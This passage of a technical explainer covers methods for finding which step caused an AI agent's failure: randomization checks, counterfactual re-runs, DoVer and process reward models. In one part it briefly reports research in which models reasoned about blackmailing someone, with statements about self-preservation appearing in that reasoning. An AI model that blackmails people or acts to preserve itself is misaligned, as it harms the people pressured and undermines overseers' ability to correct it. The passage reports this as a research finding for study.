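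They then trained autoencoders on the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, and compared them with versions that had little freedom to learn. One version kept its directions $d_j$ fixed at random values. Another fixed the weights that decide when each direction is active. A third could move its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the paper's headline comparisons between full training and the random baselines:

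| Measure | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a short description predicts when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The near-ties are striking, but the third version isn't very random. A direction that starts unrelated to a concept can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it and still satisfy the 0.8 rule, whereas two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The versions with completely fixed parts did clearly worse on two measures. They reproduced only 58% and 60% of the variation, and the one with fixed directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 on changing facts.

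Predicting a concept from one feature is the weakest test. At one setting, completely random directions scored 0.70, the same as fully trained ones. Among 73,728 features, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures can't establish that an autoencoder works, but they don't conclude that autoencoders are useless.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model instead. In many settings, especially with larger models, autoencoders trained on a random model got description scores close to those for the trained model. Scores fell to about chance only when the researchers replaced each word's input with fresh noise. However, features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, while features from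 the trained model's later layers responded to a wider range. If a tool reports an "error" feature, that feature should therefore be tested on failures described in other words.

### Randomizing a step-scoring tool

An engineer can run the label check on transcripts by shuffling the outcome labels across the training runs, refitting the whole tool, and applying the original and refitted versions to the same unseen failed runs. The refitted scorer should predict outcomes no better than chance, and the two versions should rarely blame the same step. They may still agree fairly often if both favour late steps. The engineer can measure how much agreement this causes by comparing the original tool's answer for each run with the refitted tool's answers for other runs of the same length. The two versions should agree no more often than this when applied to the same run.

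If failed runs tend to be longer, the check is worth repeating with labels shuffled only among runs of equal length. The refitted scorer can still use length, so any blame that remains may come from length alone.

The check also works on tools that never train a scorer. OAT, for example, learns only from successes, and shuffling the labels would mix in failures. If its scores hardly changed, it would be detecting unusual steps in general, and the outcome labels would have added little.

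Randomizing the outcome scorer is quicker but easier to misread. Suppose that the scorer is a weighted sum, so that step $i$ gets the score

$$s_i = w \cdot h_i$$

where $h_i$ is its hidden state. Random weights $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely and rank the steps in opposite orders. The average rank correlation with the original scores is therefore exactly zero for any set of transcripts, and the tool passes automatically.

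Counting how often the same step comes first is more informative. If step 8 of the Lyon run has a very unusual hidden state, it will come first with about half of all random weights and last with the other half, whereas ten interchangeable steps would each come first 10% of the time. If the trained scorer also blames step 8, that may be because the step stands out, not because of anything the scorer learned about failure. But the step that stands out could also be the right one, as with the single digit.

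Randomizing the scorer won't change which step is blamed by a judge that reads the log, because the judge never uses the scorer. This shows that the judge can't explain the scorer's predictions, but it may still find the agent's mistake.

A third version replaces the language model that supplies the hidden states with one that has the same design but random weights, then refits the tool. If the tool still blames the same step, it is probably responding to particular words or positions, since a random model preserves both. This goes further than SOAP's random-basis comparison, which kept the trained model's hidden states.

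A tool can pass all three versions and still blame the wrong step in the Lyon run. If the scorer has learned that retries predict failure, shuffling the labels or randomizing the weights removes that association, and the blame moves away from step 8. The tool passes because its output depends on the model, even though it never identified step 3.

### Successful runs and reworded steps

An engineer can also run the tool on successful transcripts. The highest score it gives any step should usually be lower there than in failed runs of the same task and similar length. The engineer can measure this by estimating the probability that a random failed run has a higher top score than a random successful one. A value near 0.5 means that the tool's top scores are about as high in successful runs as in failed ones.

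Some tools can't do well on this check. If a tool rescales its scores to add up to 1, some step always gets a large share. OAT sets its threshold so that 20% of the steps in successful runs lie above it, which means it flags about two steps in a successful ten-step run. Some of those flags may mark mistakes the agent later fixed.

Other tools are almost guaranteed to pass. If an outcome scorer takes the maximum over steps and predicts outcomes well, its top scores will by construction be higher for failed runs, even if every top score falls on a retry.

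Rewording a step tests whether blame depends on style. The engineer could change "Querying orders for this account" at step 3 to "Fetching this account's orders" without changing the account number, the tool call or its result. If blame doesn't depend on style, the blamed step should stay the same and the scores should change only slightly. It helps to reword every step in turn, several times each, and to have this done by a writer who doesn't know which step the interpretability tool blamed.

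To judge whether rewording step 3 changes its score only slightly, the engineer can compare that change with the effect of correcting the error. The correction replaces the wrong account number in step 3 with the right one and leaves the rest of the transcript unchanged. If rewording moves the score as much as the correction does, the score mostly reflects the wording. The comparison is only approximate because the corrected transcript no longer makes sense as a whole.

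A rule that always blames the last step passes the rewording check perfectly. A tool that reads the text can also pass for the wrong reason, as Xu and Gao's word-count classifier did on the paraphrased faults in ALFAgent. People need the blame to be stable if they are going to act on it, but the Lyon tool could blame step 8 in every wording whether or not that step caused the failure.

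## Can re-running the agent replace step labels?

Rewording or deleting a step changes the outcome scorer's input, but the agent never gets to respond to the change. A re-run restores the agent's messages and environment to a chosen point in the transcript and lets the agent continue afresh from there. For the Lyon run, the engineer can continue the agent 20 times from just before step 3, then 20 times from just after it, when the agent has already queried the wrong account. If the agent succeeds much less often from the second point, step 3 made failure more likely.

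Let $p_t$ be the probability of success when steps 1 to $t$ stay fixed and the agent continues from there. The effect of step $t$ is the drop

$$\Delta_t = p_{t-1} - p_t$$

Suppose that 14 of the 20 re-runs succeed from before step 3 and 3 of 20 from after it. The estimated drop is 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{20} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{20}} \approx 0.13$$

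A 95% interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.80, so twenty re-runs on each side are enough to show that step 3 did serious harm but too few to measure that harm precisely.

With unlimited re-runs, the whole Lyon run might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Agent continues after | Chance of success | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh start) | 0.72 | – |
| Step 1, the plan | 0.72 | 0 |
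| Step 2, the account lookup | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Step 3, the wrong query | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Step 4, the error message | 0.15 | 0 |
| Step 7, the third retry | 0.07 | 0.08 over three steps |
| Step 8, the fourth retry | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Step 9, the fifth retry | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Step 10, the wrong answer | 0 | 0.03 |

Step 8 looks bad in the transcript, but success was already unlikely by then, so the step barely lowers the chance of success. This is why re-runs largely avoid downstream contamination.

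The drops add up to 0.72, the chance of success at the start, because a failed run always ends at zero. If the agent solves a task only 2% of the time, the drops across all steps total only 0.02. Re-runs can't locate the fault in such a run, even if a human reader could.

The biggest drop in the chance of success also needn't come at the first mistake. If the agent usually read the error message and switched accounts, the chance of success after step 3 might still be 0.60. Most of the drop would then come during the retries, when this run failed to recover.

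### How many re-runs are enough?

Small effects are expensive to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.70 to 0.60 at the usual 5% significance level, the engineer needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.60 \times 0.40)}{0.10^2} \approx 350$$

re-runs on each side. The same formula gives about nine for a fall from 0.70 to 0.15. Re-runs are good at finding one large mistake and poor at ranking several small ones.

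Neighboring steps can share re-runs, because "after step 3" and "before step 4" are the same point. At 20 re-runs per point, a ten-step transcript takes 200 re-runs and a fifty-step one takes 1,000. At 350 per point, the fifty-step transcript would take 17,500. Choosing the step with the largest measured drop also exaggerates that drop, because the measurements are noisy. Among ten harmless steps with 20 re-runs per point, the largest measured drop would typically be around 0.2, so the engineer should confirm the chosen step with fresh re-runs.

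### Re-sampling a step or correcting it

Re-running the agent from just before step 3 re-samples that step: the agent chooses again and may pick the wrong account again. Correcting the step means replacing its action with the right one and continuing from there. Zhang and colleagues' definition of a decisive step requires correction, because it depends on what would have happened if the action had been right.

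The two can give very different answers. Suppose the agent succeeds 84% of the time after querying the right account and 15% after querying the wrong one. If it repeats the mistake with probability $q$ when it chooses again, re-sampling measures

$$\Delta = (1-q)(0.84 - 0.15)$$

The drop is 0.55 for an occasional slip ($q = 0.2$) but only 0.07 for a habit ($q = 0.9$), and detecting the smaller drop would take nearly 500 re-runs on each side. Correcting the step would raise the chance of success by 0.69 in both cases. Re-sampling therefore understates the effect of habitual mistakes, which are probably the ones an engineer most wants to fix.

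To correct a step, someone has to supply the right action, and the agent may ignore words it wouldn't have written. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into the reasoning of models that were deciding whether to blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern had almost no effect, but sentences with similar meaning had much larger effects when the model itself had generated them at that point. For the Lyon run, the engineer could instead re-sample step 3 until the agent picks the right account, then continue from there. With $q = 0.9$, each usable version takes about ten attempts.

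Editing the transcript also isn't enough if the mistake changed the environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that the corrected history then doesn't match the environment. If step 3 had deleted an account, the engineer would have to correct the message and restore the database to its state before step 3.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) re-samples, but compares each set of re-runs with the original failure instead of with re-runs from the next point. Early, harmless steps then appear to have an effect, because starting again from step 1 also gives the agent another chance at step 3. Shah therefore blames the latest step from which a statistically significant share of re-runs succeed.

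A problem with this rule is that the step it blames depends on the number of re-runs. In the Lyon run, 20 re-runs from after step 3 gave 3 successes, too few for Shah's bootstrap interval (calculated by repeatedly resampling the results) to exclude zero, so the rule blames step 3. With 200 re-runs per point, even the 3% chance of recovery just before step 10 would probably be significant, and the rule would blame the final answer instead. Comparing neighbouring points avoids this problem.

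### Testing suspected causes with DoVer

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, tested suspected causes of failure by correcting them. Their procedure works as follows:

1. A language model divides the log into attempts, each beginning with a plan or a revised plan.
2. For each attempt, the model names a step that it suspects.
3. It writes a correction, which is either a new plan or a clearer instruction from the coordinating agent to another agent.
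4. The system restores its state at that step, inserts the correction and continues. It does this three times.

Re-running the agents first required collecting new failures, because the published logs contain only the agents' messages, which aren't enough to restore a run. An engineer who may want re-runs later therefore needs to save the full state from the start.

| Failed tasks | Suspected steps tested | Re-runs that succeeded | Confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
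|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench tasks from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA tasks from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16% | 21% | 58% |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 35% | 24% | 29% |
| School mathematics (GSMPlus) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – |

A suspicion counts as confirmed if at least two of the three re-runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carry out the correction in at least two re-runs but make little progress. The remaining suspicions count as partly confirmed. Language models judge the agents' progress and whether they followed the correction.

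Luck probably accounts for some of the recoveries. If an uncorrected re-run succeeded 20% of the time, a wrong suspicion would pass the two-out-of-three test 10% of the time. When Ma and colleagues simply re-ran the 57 failed Who&When tasks from the start, five succeeded. For comparison, they also tried two methods that critique the final answer and then revise it or continue the run, and neither rescued any of 26 failures. That shows the value of going back to an earlier step, but continuing from the same step without a correction would have been a better control for luck.

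In DoVer, the model that writes the corrections also sees the right answer to the task. A correction could therefore help by passing on information about that answer, even if the suspected step was harmless. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a related system, REFLECT, that uses placebo messages and repairs at the wrong step as controls. DoVer's results would be more convincing with both controls.

A suspicion may also be refuted only because the correction was bad. In many inconclusive cases, the agents lacked an ability that no instruction could supply. For example, the browsing agent couldn't jump to the bottom of a page or process PDF files. After Ma and colleagues fixed both problems, corrections solved three previously inconclusive tasks. The missing tool explains such failures better than any step does.

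Ma and colleagues also examined the existing labels on 29 long Who&When runs and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine runs, the agents had made several separate attempts, each of which could contain its own decisive mistake. In five, two agents shared the fault, and in seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. Some runs had more than one of these problems. GPT-5 picked the labelled step in 53% of the runs whose labels seemed certain and 7% of the others. The uncertain runs may be harder, but problems with the labels probably explain some of the low scores on Who&When.

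*CausalFlow* (2026) tested a similar approach on more than 3,000 problems in mathematics, coding, question answering and medical browsing. It replaced suspected steps, re-ran what followed, and found a minimal repair for 42.7% of the failed runs. A successful repair shows that correcting one step was enough, but correcting another step might also have worked. Ma and colleagues found that different corrections could each rescue the same run. To identify the decisive step, the engineer also has to test the earlier candidates.

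### What mathematics researchers learned from re-runs

Since 2023, researchers have used re-runs in place of step labels, on a much larger scale, to train process reward models for language models that do mathematics. A process reward model scores every step of a solution instead of only its final answer.

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a second model, the "completer", finish each partial solution several times. A step's soft estimate is the share of these completions that reach the right answer, and its hard estimate is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. Using eight completions per step, they labelled about 440,000 solutions without human annotators.

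On 160 steps that they labelled by hand, the hard estimate was right 86% of the time with four completions. More completions made it worse, because even a wrong step eventually leads to a lucky recovery. If the completer recovers from a wrong step with probability 0.15, the hard estimate calls that step correct with probability

$$1 - 0.85^N$$

which is 48% for four completions, 73% for eight and 96% for twenty. The soft estimate doesn't have this problem, since its expected value stays at 0.15.

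The 86% also somewhat overstates how accurate the labels would be for an agent. The 160 steps came from a collection of school problems, and the completer had trained on an expanded version of that collection. *Math-Shepherd* reports that labels were markedly worse when the completer hadn't seen the questions in training, as would be the case for an agent handling a new customer's request.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained reward models on labels from re-runs, from a language-model judge and from people. This team is from Alibaba and is separate from the team that built Who&When. They tested the models on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The benchmark's F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions.

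| Source of the step labels | Training solutions | F1 on ProcessBench | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-runs (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Re-runs (the team's own data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge, on the same 860,000 solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were the best overall for finding errors, despite being the smallest dataset, but the result depended heavily on problem difficulty. On school problems, the team's re-run labels led to a higher F1 than human labels (74.0 against 68.2). On olympiad problems, they led to a much lower F1 (19.4 against 50.7), and the model trained on them wrongly found fault with more than half of the flawless solutions.

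The likely reason is that these estimates measure the chance of finishing from a given point, which also depends on how hard the rest of the problem is. Suppose the completer solves a problem 5% of the time. After a good first step, there is a 66% chance that all eight completions will fail and the hard estimate will label the step as wrong. Measuring the drop in success from before the step to after it avoids this bias, because the chance was just as low before the step. But that takes more re-runs, and both sets of labels in the table used only the chance after the step.

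The Alibaba team got better labels by keeping only the solutions for which the judge and the re-runs agreed on where the error was, about 40% of the total. A model trained on these found errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for all the solutions, and much better than one trained on re-run labels alone. An engineer could filter transcripts the same way, but the two methods may agree mostly on easy failures.

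### Why picking the best answer misled

The last column of the table comes from best-of-N selection, which was then the usual way to evaluate such models. A language model writes $N$ solutions (eight here), the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and the researchers check the final answer. By this measure, the model trained on the team's re-run labels came first and the one trained on human labels came third. The differences are small, and choosing the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than all four models.

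Zhang and colleagues found that many solutions reach the right answer through faulty steps, especially on harder problems. A reward model that detects the faulty steps may reject such a solution and so score lower than a model that misses them. Several published reward models gave their lowest step score to the final step in over 40% of solutions, which suggests they were mostly scoring the answer.

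An engineer who chooses between step-scoring tools by how well they identify successful runs could likewise end up with one whose scores depend only on the last message.

### Re-running from every sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied re-runs to the sentences in a model's reasoning. They chose ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. For every sentence, they generated 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 in which the model wrote a new one. They then measured how much the distribution of final answers differed between the two sets.

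If the new sentence means the same as the old one, the comparison says little about whether the sentence matters. They therefore counted only replacements whose meaning was sufficiently different:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ is its replacement, and $A$ and $A'$ are the final answers with the original and with the replacement. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two distributions differ. For habitual mistakes, this method is better than plain re-sampling because samples that repeat the mistake no longer dilute the effect. But a different sentence isn't necessarily a correct one, so this still isn't the decisive-step test.

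Sentences where the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier one had the most influence, and routine calculations had less. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits a number has and was likely to give the wrong answer, 20. At sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point would not have revealed this effect, because it had not yet done the calculation. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence in one takes about 14,000 continuations.

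The study also shows how to use re-runs to check a tool that reads a model's internals. Bogdan and colleagues identified attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences and compared the attention each sentence received with its effect on later sentences in the re-runs. The average rank correlation was 0.22. A second method, which blocks attention to one sentence and measures the change in later ones, correlated with the re-runs at 0.20. Some disagreement is natural because re-runs are noisy and include indirect effects, but correlations this low would still be a poor basis for choosing which step to blame.

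Removed content can also reappear later in the re-run. The Lyon agent might choose the right account at step 3 but query the wrong one at step 5, making the original mistake look less harmful than it was. Macar and colleagues dealt with this by re-sampling until the content of a removed sentence did not reappear in the rest of the reasoning. In the blackmail experiments, statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove and had almost no effect on the decision, while sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect.

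### Several steps at fault

Re-runs can put all the blame on the first of two mistakes even when the engineer needs to fix both. Suppose an agent has to report two figures, gets both wrong and never rechecks either. The first mistake lowers the chance of success from 0.80 to zero, so the second can't lower it further.

If one agent makes a slip that a checker catches 90% of the time, the slip might lower the chance of success from 0.90 to 0.81. If the checker misses it, the chance falls to zero. Re-running the agent would then attribute nearly all of the failure to the checker, only because the checker's mistake was less likely.

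Shah uses the Shapley value to share the blame in such cases, keeping different sets of steps fixed while the agent re-samples the rest. In an artificial process that failed only if two steps both went wrong, the method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step about zero. The method will be harder to use on real transcripts, because keeping the query at step 3 while re-sampling the lookup at step 2 could produce a query for an account number that the agent has never seen.

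### Restoring the agent and its environment

A restored run can differ from the original without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states in a test environment where tools fail at random, then continued each with a fixed script instead of a language model. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original continuation in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the random-number generator's position, and adding it removed every difference.

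The final result was the same in all 24 states, because the script retried failed calls until they worked. For estimating success rates, different random draws are acceptable as long as their distribution is right. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also found a more serious error. In a second environment, copying the saved database files back had no effect until they reset some cached connections, and no error message warned them. An engineer who missed this would continue the agent from the wrong state. Comparing a few restored runs with continuations of the original process is a sensible precaution.

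Side effects are a harder limit on re-running. Shah excludes tools that change the real world and uses simulated ones instead. If the Lyon agent had emailed the shop owner at step 2, 20 re-runs from before that step would send 20 more emails. Returning stored tool results helps only while the agent repeats its original calls. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp regenerated 56 model calls in one customer-service test, 52 had already diverged from the original run.

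A model update also changes what the re-runs measure. Suppose the agent's provider replaces the model a month after the Lyon failure, and the new model recovers from the wrong account 65% of the time. The drop at step 3 almost disappears, although the old agent's mistake was just as damaging. The engineer needs to record the model version and settings with each transcript and keep that version available. Even then, a hosted model may not give the same reply to the same request. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model, and none of the four pairs of replies matched.

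### Using re-runs to calibrate a cheap tool

Yeh and colleagues report that their tool, OAT, runs 200 to 5,000 times faster than methods that prompt a language model, so it could easily score all ten thousand of the engineer's logs. If each log had ten steps, re-running every step about 20 times would take about two million re-runs. The engineer can instead re-run only a sample of logs and use the results to learn when to trust OAT. Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept this kind of evidence if the sample is representative and the report gives the tool's calibration and uncertainty.

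The engineer could draw 100 failed runs at random and measure the drop at the tool's top-scored step in each, with 20 re-runs on each side, for a total of 4,000 re-runs. Measuring the drop at the best position rule's step would take up to 4,000 more. If the drop was above 0.3 in 60 of the runs for the tool's steps and in 25 for the position rule's, the tool would clearly be improving on the position rule.

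This shows whether the tool finds harmful steps, but not whether it finds the most harmful one. If step 3 of a run has a drop of 0.55, a tool that names a step with a drop of 0.32 would pass this test and still miss the main mistake. To check whether the tool finds the most harmful step, the engineer has to re-run the agent from every point in at least some of the transcripts. Testing whether it finds the decisive step would also require corrected actions.

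To calibrate the scores, it is more efficient to spread the re-runs over many transcripts. Macar and colleagues did something similar when they studied how a model evaluates job applicants. They continued each reasoning text only once from each sentence, then averaged over groups of similar sentences from hundreds of texts. With 4,000 re-runs, the engineer could take 2,000 failures and continue each once from before the blamed step and once from after it. A single pair gives almost no information about its own transcript, but the average over 500 pairs has a standard error of about 0.03.

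The engineer can then group the transcripts into quarters by the tool's top score. If the average drop is 0.45 in the highest quarter and 0.04 in the lowest, the step the tool blames is worth acting on only when the score is high. If the drop doesn't vary with the score, the engineer can't use the score to decide when to trust the tool.

The sample has to resemble the logs the engineer will use the tool on. It will be missing runs that sent emails or changed live records, so the calibration may not apply to them. Tasks that the agent almost never solves should stay in the sample, but the engineer should report them separately, because a near-zero drop on these tasks doesn't indicate whether the tool was right. Otherwise, the average over all tasks would make a good tool look worse on a hard set of tasks than on an easy one.
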